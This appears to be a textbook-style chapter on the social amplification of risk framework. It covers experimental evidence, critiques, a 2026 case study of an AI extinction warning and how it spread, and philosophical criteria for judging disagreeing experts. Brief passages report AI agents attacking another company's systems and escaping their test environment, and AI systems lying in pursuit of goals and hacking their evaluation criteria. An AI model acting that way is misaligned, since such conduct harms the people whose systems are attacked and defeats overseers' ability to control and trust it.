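The framework suggests several reasons. Radon rarely produces a risk event, because nothing happens on a particular day for journalists to report. The cancer appears years later, and a doctor usually cannot tell whether radon caused it. No company released the gas, so activists have no opponent and residents have nobody to blame. People also associate their homes with safety, and if none of their neighbors has tested for radon, they are unlikely to think of it themselves. Few people then test or ventilate their houses, and this inaction feeds back into the physical risk by leaving the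 gas in place.

This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. If radon had caused a panic, the same framework could have explained that too, since the gas is radioactive and invisible, nobody chooses to breathe it, and it gets into children's bedrooms. To test whether the framework can do more than explain outcomes in hindsight, researchers have to collect data on many events or watch a message change as people pass it on.

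### Tests of the framework

Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992) studied 128 hazard events in the United States, comparing each event's physical consequences, press coverage, laypeople's perceptions, public response, and eventual social and economic impacts. Perceptions and responses were more closely related to how many people an event had exposed than to how many it had killed or injured, which fits the public reaction to Three Mile Island. They concluded that social amplification mattered as much for the eventual impacts as direct physical harm did. These correlations do not establish causation, since press coverage can follow public concern as well as increase it. A list of events is also poorly suited to studying attenuation, because the most neglected hazards may never produce an event that gets listed.

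The second approach resembles the children's game of telephone. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) formed 15 chains of up to ten people each. The first person in a chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it freely with the second person. The second then talked to the third, and so on.

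The facts deteriorated quickly. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Only three reached the end, all distorted, along with two that other people had added. Different chains ended on different topics, such as breast-feeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another. The overall tone lasted better than the facts, especially if it was negative. According to the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, the tenth speaker made about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only 11% as many positive ones.

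Speakers who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and keep alarming ones, although this correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then moved toward the tone of what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues modeled this as

new view = old view + *s* × (tone − old view),

where a view runs from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), the tone is the negative share of all positive and negative statements, and *s* is the strength of social influence, which they estimated at 0.45. A listener who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.58. In their simulations, a perfectly neutral message became alarming as it passed through a group of worried people, and reassuring in a group of unworried people. In the end the message only restored the opinions that the group had started with.

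The model leaves out the constant of −0.14 in the line fitted to the data, which means that a listener who heard a message that exactly matched her earlier view came away somewhat less worried. This may not mean much, because hardly anyone had heard of triclosan, and the "earlier view" was each person's opinion of chemicals in food and cosmetics. But it does mean that the messages became more negative without clear evidence that the participants became more afraid.

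Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, had 154 people pass written messages along 14 chains. Half of the chains dealt with nuclear energy, which most people dread, and half with food additives, which they dread less. The first person in each chain read four articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. Excluding neutral statements, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy across all positions in the chains were negative, compared with 65% for food additives.

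Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person received the original articles again as well as the fifth person's message. These people distorted fewer statements than those in the other branch (20% against 61%) and added more new statements, but their messages were not significantly less negative. They seem to have used the balanced articles to get their facts right while still passing on mostly bad news. If that holds outside the laboratory, an agency that answers an alarming rumor with a balanced fact sheet may correct the details without reducing the alarm.

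The evidence for this is thin, though. Only seven chains dealt with each topic, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the articles. The gap between 74% and 65% is also less certain than it looks, because Jagiello and Hills treated the 154 messages as independent, although most responded to an earlier message in the same chain. They conclude that negativity rose faster for the dreaded topic, but their test found no significant difference in how it rose. Equal numbers of statements on each side also don't make a text balanced if some statements matter more than others. The nuclear articles included both the Chernobyl disaster and the taxes that an average plant pays, and someone who passed on Chernobyl but left out the taxes may have been using good judgment.

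Both experiments used convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit. Jagiello and Hills advertised around two universities and offered the chance to win a £20 voucher, and their participants were mostly in their early twenties. Such samples can show that a mechanism exists, in this case that a message can become more negative without any journalist, activist or company interfering with it. Because Jagiello and Hills assigned topics at random, they could also compare one topic with the other. But nobody can infer from 14 chains how strong the effect is in a whole country, where people hear the same news from several sources and can ask someone they trust. Circumstances can even reverse the effect. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, people under stress were less concerned about a risk and passed on less alarming messages.

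### Hidden hazards

None of these tests says much about dangers that never become news. Jeanne and Roger Kasperson called them *hidden hazards* and distinguished five types by what keeps them hidden:

- *Global elusive hazards* build up slowly and across borders, with a long delay between cause and harm. Climate change was one for decades.
- *Ideological hazards* are bound up with beliefs or benefits that a society prizes, so people play down the harm. Handguns in the United States are a plausible example.
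- *Marginal hazards* affect people at the edges of a society, such as migrant farm workers who handle pesticides, whom the people at its center rarely see.
- *Amplification-driven hazards* do much of their damage through secondary impacts, which ordinary risk assessments leave out.
- *Value-threatening hazards* change institutions and ways of life faster than a society can respond.

Sometimes a company or agency mutes a warning on purpose, but most of these hazards can stay hidden without anyone intending it. People and organizations need some reason to pass a warning on. A distant danger gives journalists no event to report. The victims of a diffuse danger seldom organize, because each has only a small stake in it and they may not know about one another. Anyone who raises an ideologically awkward danger may lose their audience, because they are saying that something the audience values or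 profits from does harm.

*The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) reviews recent studies of attenuation. One concerns systemic risks, which spread through connected systems such as finance or the climate. People seem to underrate these risks because the harm feels far away, its course is uncertain and ambiguous, and they do not trust the scientific assessments. Another study concerns the American opioid crisis, in which signs of danger increased for years before 2011 while the public response remained muted. The researchers found that the framework helped them describe how people handled those signs, but that it gave too little weight to economic incentives and provided no way to judge whether the response was appropriate.

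An official should therefore not treat public calm as evidence of safety. The label "hidden" is also too easy to apply, since anyone worried about a danger can say that society is ignoring it. The label is accurate only if the danger is real, and the framework provides no way to establish that.

### Amplified compared with what?

The framework's main critics, Steve Rayner and Arie Rip, raised a similar problem as early as 1988. An engineer can measure an amplifier's input and compare it with its output. If society amplifies risk, the input should be the actual risk and the output the public response. Calling the response to Three Mile Island "amplified" then means that it was stronger than the accident warranted. But Kasperson and colleagues explicitly deny that there is a "true" risk which society distorts, and without one it is unclear what the response was stronger than. Anyone who does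 assume a true level of risk in practice takes it from technical experts. Rayner objected that the framework thus treats the experts' view as correct and everybody else's as a distortion of it.

Their own examples support Rayner, because they rely on technical assessments to describe the physical consequences of Three Mile Island as minor and radon as a significant hazard. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic*, an essay on the framework, adds that it is unclear whether amplification makes a risk "louder" or "riskier". There is also no scale with a midpoint at which a response is neither amplified nor attenuated.

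When experts agree, "amplified" can mean "stronger than the experts' assessment would suggest". That definition fails when they disagree, as the volcano experts did in Guadeloupe. Judged by Tazieff's assessment, the evacuation was a huge overreaction, but judged by Tomblin's, it was a reasonable response and staying put would have been attenuation. The definition also fails for warnings about AI, on which experts are at least as divided. Anyone who says the public has amplified a warning that experts dispute is siding with some of those experts, perhaps without noticing.

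Kasperson and colleagues gave a partial answer in 1988, arguing that technical assessments are too narrow because they count deaths and damage but leave out things like fairness and the loss of confidence in institutions. A strong public response can correct for these omissions, so an "amplified" response is not necessarily excessive. This argument defends the public against the charge of irrationality, but it still depends on having a single technical assessment to start from.

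Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, give up that starting point. They treat amplification as something people attribute to one another to explain why they respond so differently to the same danger. An official might say that the newspapers are amplifying a disease outbreak, while the newspapers accuse the official of playing it down. Researchers can study who makes such accusations and what follows from them without deciding who is right. They can still make predictions, too. Busby and Onggo built a computer model of outbreaks of diseases that spread from animals to people, in which the actors' views of risk are subjective. The actors' responses became much more polarized, and in some versions anxiety stayed higher and economic activity lower indefinitely after the outbreak. These results depend on the designers' assumptions about how people behave,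 which the model cannot confirm.

This approach has a considerable drawback for decision makers, because a minister who asks whether the public is overreacting will learn only that some people say it is.

In a more modest sense, amplification can be measured without knowing the true risk, by comparing the message a station receives with the message it sends. An outsider who knew both the committee's private odds and Sencer's memorandum could have seen that the memorandum amplified those odds, whatever the real danger of swine flu. The experiments with chains of people also measure amplification this way. Officials can use this comparison to investigate where a warning changed and who changed it, even while the experts are still arguing. Whether the public's final response was proportionate depends on the disputed evidence itself.

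Other critics say that the framework cannot be tested and only helps explain events afterwards. According to the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues, its defenders reply that it is a framework, not a theory, and can help organize evidence without predicting anything. That is a fair reply, and Kasperson and colleagues called it only a "fledgling conceptual framework" in 1988. But if the framework doesn't make predictions, nobody can cite it as evidence that a particular warning will be blown out of proportion.

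### Active audiences and social media

People interpret media coverage of risk rather than simply absorbing it. *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a study published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, examined how British newspapers and television covered risk in the first half of 1999 and how laypeople made sense of it. People compared the coverage with their own experience, what they already knew and other sources. Journalists also interpreted risk information and responded to their audiences' concerns, so influence ran in both directions. An official therefore cannot predict how the public will respond just by counting alarming headlines. The study concluded that the 1988 framework raises useful questions but does not fully explain the media's impact. These findings do not strictly contradict the framework, which treats every recipient as a station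 that can amplify or weaken a signal.

Since 2020, revisions have dealt largely with social media, which did not exist in 1988. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues point out that anyone who receives a message can now broadcast it to the world within minutes. Platforms' algorithms determine which messages most people see, and the platforms profit from content that provokes outrage, so Kasperson and colleagues question whether amplification online is still "social". The same post can also alarm one audience and reassure another. People may share a warning widely in order to mock it, so wider reach doesn't necessarily mean more amplification, as Wardman and Löfstedt argue in work cited by *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*.

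Other revisions widen the framework's scope. In a study of disputes over offshore wind farms in the United States, Ram and Webler pointed out that people can amplify or attenuate a technology's benefits as well as its risks. Larson and colleagues applied the framework to vaccine hesitancy, where the feedback on the physical risk is much clearer than in the reactor example. If rumors about a vaccine persuade enough people to refuse it, the disease spreads more easily, including among people who never heard the rumors.

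Cox and colleagues found that distrust spread from one technology to another. In workshops, members of the British public discussed new methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Many distrusted assurances about these methods because of an earlier controversy over fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock. A recurrent complaint was "but they told us it was safe". Participants judged the experts on carbon removal by promises about fracking that those experts had not made.

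## How the extinction warnings of September 2026 spread

The participants in Cox's workshops distrusted experts who promised that a technology was safe. Some of the people who build AI, however, have been warning since 2023 that it may not be safe. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the signatories included the chief executives of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, deadline or remedy, so people who disagreed about all of these could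 sign it.

Politicians took some notice, and the British government hosted a summit on AI safety that November. But *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess extreme risks in public, quotes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about extinction and called for discussion of the harms of existing AI instead. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both the letter and the statement.

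### From Coxon's post to the White House

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years in AI research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that his argument was narrower than these phrases suggest. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone to take such a risk.

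The post's most striking claim was about what AI developers believe, which colleagues could confirm from their own experience, and several soon did. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's center for AI standards, also saw a meaningful risk.

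These replies made it much more credible that people inside the companies were sincerely afraid, but they added little evidence that the fear was justified. Nobody explained step by step how what the researchers had observed could lead to human extinction. Hubinger's estimate was also well above the median answers in the surveys of AI experts, so support from a few colleagues could easily mislead outsiders about what the field as a whole believed.

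Some journalists slightly altered the warnings they reported. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by saying that three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger's estimate ran to about 2036. Hubinger had written that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Stanciuc quoted this accurately but then paraphrased it more definitely, as Anthropic having no plan and not being on a path to one. Both changes made the warning more alarming. But Axios also said that nobody was describing an imminent threat, and that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

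The next day Coxon gave an interview about his motives. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have gained full rights to his shares, and said he therefore had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but worried that the race would lead it to do so later. That charge is much milder than one might expect from his post, in which he said that neither company was "acting responsibly". Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reported the favorable detail about his shares, but its headline made him a comic figure.

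Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as "fear of data centers, fear of change" and other fears combined in "one well-written tweet". This shifted attention from AI to the psychology of people who fear it. Michael was not a neutral judge. The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) describes a long dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company.

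Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered an answer in a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) reproduces a New York Times report on his proposals. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and democratic governments to agree on safety standards, and he said other countries, including authoritarian ones, would eventually have to join in. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed that development should slow.

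Amodei also raised a different danger. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had attacked the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but far short of extinction, and evidence about it would not settle Coxon's claim. The summary of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* gave only the lower end of his range, "in as little as six months".

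President Donald Trump responded mainly to the calls for a slowdown. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that on September 13 he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", but acknowledged that some regulation was needed. The next day he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he said that only China was happy about the conspiracy against AI, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax.

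Coxon had described what researchers fear and who should decide about it. Trump instead accused the people raising the alarm of dishonesty and asked his audience to think about China, so someone who first heard of the warning through his posts would have learned nothing about why some researchers believe it.

### Why this post spread when earlier ones did not

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views after a day and more than 150 million after two. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares it with similar posts by more senior people. Jan Leike's post about his resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post about his resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

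Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the audience had changed. In February and March 2026, American opinion turned against data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. By September, at least 71% of people in two national polls opposed having one built near them. Michael said something similar, but with scorn. This shift may well be part of the explanation, but somebody who objects to a data center because of electricity bills has no particular reason to believe warnings of human extinction.

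Lichtenberg also considers an *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which hearing a claim more often makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. Cascades can start almost by accident, for instance when an algorithm happens to show a post to many people early on. They can spread true claims as well as false ones, so an outsider can't tell from the number of views whether Coxon was right.

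The warning may also have spread because the July cyberattack gave people a concrete event to connect with it, and because Coxon's former colleagues backed him almost immediately. But a letter from July 2026 is some evidence against both the data center and cyberattack explanations. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter drew far less attention, even though it came after the turn against data centers and after the OpenAI models had escaped their test environment. One person giving up a job may make a better story than a long list of names, or chance may have played a large part. There are too few cases to separate these influences.

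The view count is also weak evidence of agreement. At one point Lichtenberg restates 100 million views as "over 100 million accounts", but one person can view a post several times, and some people will have shared it to mock it. Opinion polls are a better guide to what the public thought.

### What the polls asked

Polls from before and after the episode asked about AI in quite different ways:

- In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters about the Center for AI Safety's sentence, and 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.
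- On September 18, 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- On September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival".
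- On October 8, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covered a survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. In it, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

The first and third figures, 70% and 73%, can't show whether public concern changed over the three years between them, because the polls asked different questions. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still agree that governments should work to prevent it, and may or may not be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. If Quinnipiac had asked its question in 2023, the answer might have been 50% or 80%. To measure a change, a pollster has to put the same question to similar samples at different times.

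Quinnipiac did repeat one question from its March poll, and the answers had changed little by September, when 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. So the public's overall judgment of AI seems to have barely changed after one of the most widely read warnings about it ever published. That is some evidence that the episode did not cause a general panic about AI. But the question concerned daily life, and a person can expect AI to be useful at work next year and still fear that it will kill everyone later. Opinion may also have improved over the summer and fallen back in September, which two polls six months apart would miss.

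In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and only 9% opposed it. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Safety standards might help with either, so people who support them do not necessarily want precautions against extinction in particular. Since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, many people evidently support restrictions on AI without trusting the executives who are now asking for them.

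Americans also disagreed with President Trump about AI more than they disagreed with one another. In the AP-NORC survey, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and 67% of all adults disapproved of his handling of it.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

Unlike polls taken after the event, experiments can show how warnings themselves change people's opinions, because researchers decide who reads them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used experiments to test an objection raised in the debate over SB 1047, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

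Three online experiments between February and June 2024 involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

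The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. This effect did not appear in the larger third experiment, where participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

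This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about discrimination or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about politics. Participants could rate every danger highly at once, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Critics who fear that extinction will crowd out other problems usually mean those limits, which an experiment on ratings does not test.

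In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which messages about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition. They showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four short messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and extinction came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand regulation, concluded that campaigners should talk about everyday concerns instead.

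Eleven months later, a post about extinction reached an enormous audience. Its reach shows how little one can learn from a test of short messages about a warning that comes with a resignation and colleagues vouching for it. It does not refute the test's result, because reading a post is not the same as signing a petition. The method also ranks messages only against one another, so the extinction messages might have persuaded many people and still come last. Each theme had only three messages, and one badly received message pulled down the average for mental health, so different wording might have changed the order of the lower themes.

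*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a rough idea of the effect a longer argument can have, because the Harvard audience answered the same question about extinction before and after the March 2026 event. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people there.

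People had to choose one of seven ranges, so the median's rise from 50% to 70% was a move of only one range, up from 40–60%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

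Besides being self-selected, these people answered the same question twice in one evening, so some may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the speaker hoped for. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk, and it was written by the speaker and the moderator. Its results make it plausible that newcomers change their estimates more than people who already know the arguments, but they give no basis for predicting how the general public would respond to Coxon.

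### What politicians did next

Politicians were speaking about the risk within about two days of the post. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called it "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. The post very probably prompted these remarks, since they followed so quickly and dealt with the same subject. Lichtenberg also lists Senator Bernie Sanders's work on a bill to pause AI development, but does not say whether he began it before the post.

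The larger developments are harder to credit to Coxon. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, but Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and cited the July cyberattack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. Coxon's post may have affected when Amodei published, or how many people paid attention. A few days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders were already warning publicly that AI was entering a dangerous phase.

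Trump was also under pressure before the September warnings. In May, more than 60 of his conservative allies, including Steve Bannon, urged him to require government testing of advanced AI before its release, according to the OECD's *Trump Allies Urge Mandatory Government Testing for Advanced AI Systems* (2026). He issued an order on AI oversight in June. On July 29, after the OpenAI models' escape, he told a reporter "We're looking at controls", but added that the United States must not fall behind China, according to Mitchell's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026).

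The "hoax" posts came next. On September 24, before a summit with President Xi Jinping of China, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported that he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", early in October. On November 9, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that his tone had softened.

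Trump's softer tone in November looks as though the warnings gradually won him over if the account starts on September 14, but like a return to roughly what he had said before if it starts in July. The July attack, polls showing that most Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, and the midterm elections the week before could also explain it. Crediting the September warnings would require some evidence that they changed his mind or his advisers' minds. The change may also have been small, since on November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

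## How people without expertise decide which experts to believe

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That same month, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, told readers not to worry about that scenario. Both men know far more about AI than most of the people who heard them, who could not check either claim and so had to decide whom to believe.

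In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls a layperson's choice between two disagreeing experts the novice/2-expert problem. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that laypeople who rely on experts do so blindly. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic, because a novice who usually lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have grounds to believe that one expert has better reasons than the other.

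### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Novices have trouble judging experts' arguments directly, because the arguments rest largely on what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth only specialists can judge. But novices can watch how experts handle objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. An outsider who knew nothing about influenza could have noticed that nobody at the swine flu meeting of March 1976 answered Alexander's question about when to stockpile the vaccine. Goldman warns that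 this evidence is delicate. A quick, smooth reply may come from someone who has thought about the objection before, or from someone with practice at debating.

A novice can more easily find out about an expert's interests, if nobody has concealed them. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may have an innocent explanation, such as companies mainly funding studies of their more promising drugs. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect. For example, researchers who compete for funding may all exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

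Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to believe. Novices who cannot judge an expert's claim when it is made can sometimes check it later. Only an astronomer can predict that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have some special knowledge, and the people they train probably have it too. The method requires enough predictions with known outcomes to rule out luck.

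### When the number of agreeing experts counts

A larger group of experts does not always provide more evidence than a smaller one, though siding with the larger group seems natural. Goldman gives the example of a guru with a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, and who therefore provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H, for instance that a certain technology is dangerous, and expert Y agrees. A novice who learns this should update as follows:

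odds of H afterwards = odds before × *a* × *b*

The factor *a* is the probability that X would believe H if H were true, divided by the probability that X would believe H if H were false. The factor *b* is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes H.

Suppose expert X would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it were not. X's warning is then twice as likely if the danger is real, so a novice who thought the danger 50% likely should move to 67% after hearing it. If a second expert, Y, gives the same warning after studying the question separately, and is just as reliable, the novice should move to 80%. If Y copies X, Y would agree whether or not the danger was real, so the novice should stay at 67%. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y repeats X's opinions only 40% of the time, but equally often whether X is right or wrong.

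On Goldman's account, a second expert's agreement adds evidence if that expert would have been likely to disagree had the first been wrong. This does not require experts to reach their opinions in complete isolation, which they rarely do. The second expert may learn of the danger from the first and still add evidence by looking for flaws in the reasoning that the first never considered.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could add evidence, for example, by choosing well whom to follow. If ten good physicists have no time to study a problem and all adopt the same colleague's view, their choice is some evidence that the colleague is reliable. The formula can account for this, because *b* is then above 1 for a novice who is unsure how reliable the colleague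 is. But an outsider should not dismiss people just because they got their opinion from someone else.

When experts are divided, the novice also has to compare the two camps. A smaller camp can outweigh a larger one if its members are reliable and think independently. Goldman would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. But novices often know the size of each camp and very little about how its members formed their views.

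### Anderson's criteria

Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) gives citizens a checklist for assessing what scientists tell them. She is concerned with democratic legitimacy, since citizens who cannot judge the science behind a policy may seem to be obeying experts rather than governing themselves. She argues that they only need to be able to judge whether scientists deserve trust and whether the trustworthy ones agree.

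Anderson ranks expertise in eight steps, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active researchers and, at the top, leaders of the field in question. She treats conflicts of interest, selective use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents as signs of dishonesty. She also asks whether experts answer to their peers. People fail this test if they avoid peer review, take a claim to the press before other experts have seen it, or show *dialogic irrationality*, which means repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. In her example, a critic of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, a paleontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the critic repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the critic has not responded to the evidence.

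Anderson tried the criteria on global warming, using only what someone with a high-school education could find near the top of a simple Google search, and they worked well. In one survey, 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. A petition against this view reportedly had 31,072 signers, but only 3,697 of them claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences.

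People who are able to use such criteria may not do so. Anderson describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which participants saw the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values considered the author a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%. So people's opinion of a warning may partly determine whether they accept its author as an expert, even when they think they are relying on the author's credentials.

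The climate case is also easy because there was a consensus to find. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus forms. This is sensible advice about what to believe, but it doesn't help an official decide whether to restrict a technology, since leaving it unrestricted is also a decision.

### The tests applied to AI

Both sides of the AI dispute have impressive credentials. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks such fears are misplaced. The worried side's credentials rule out the idea that only cranks take the danger seriously, but they help much less in judging how large the danger is. Hinton alone has called a 10% chance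 of extinction within 20 years "a reasonable number" and, on another occasion, put the existential threat at more than 50%.

It is also unclear which credentials matter. Whether AI could kill everyone depends on machine learning, biology, military affairs and how governments behave, and nobody is a leading expert on all four. Marcus argues that Coxon could report from experience what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, but that some of Coxon's other claims were speculative or outside his expertise, and that the media too rarely distinguish between the two.

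Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, would rank near the bottom of Anderson's scale, but he does better when judged by his track record. He has warned about AI for more than two decades. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay on Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that AI systems now do some of the worrying things Yudkowsky predicted, such as lying to people in pursuit of a goal and hacking the criteria used to evaluate them. AI companies have also raced each other much as Yudkowsky expected. Aaronson concludes that any empirically minded person should move toward Yudkowsky's view.

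This is real evidence, especially against skeptics who thought that such behavior would never appear. But to use it as Goldman intends, an outsider would need a list of all Yudkowsky's predictions, including the failures. Some of the successes may also have been easy to predict, since one can expect companies to race for a lucrative technology without accepting anything else Yudkowsky believes. The most important prediction, human extinction, will never be checkable in the way an eclipse is. Nobody could confirm it afterward, and humanity's survival until 2040 would not refute someone who had given a 10% chance of extinction by then.

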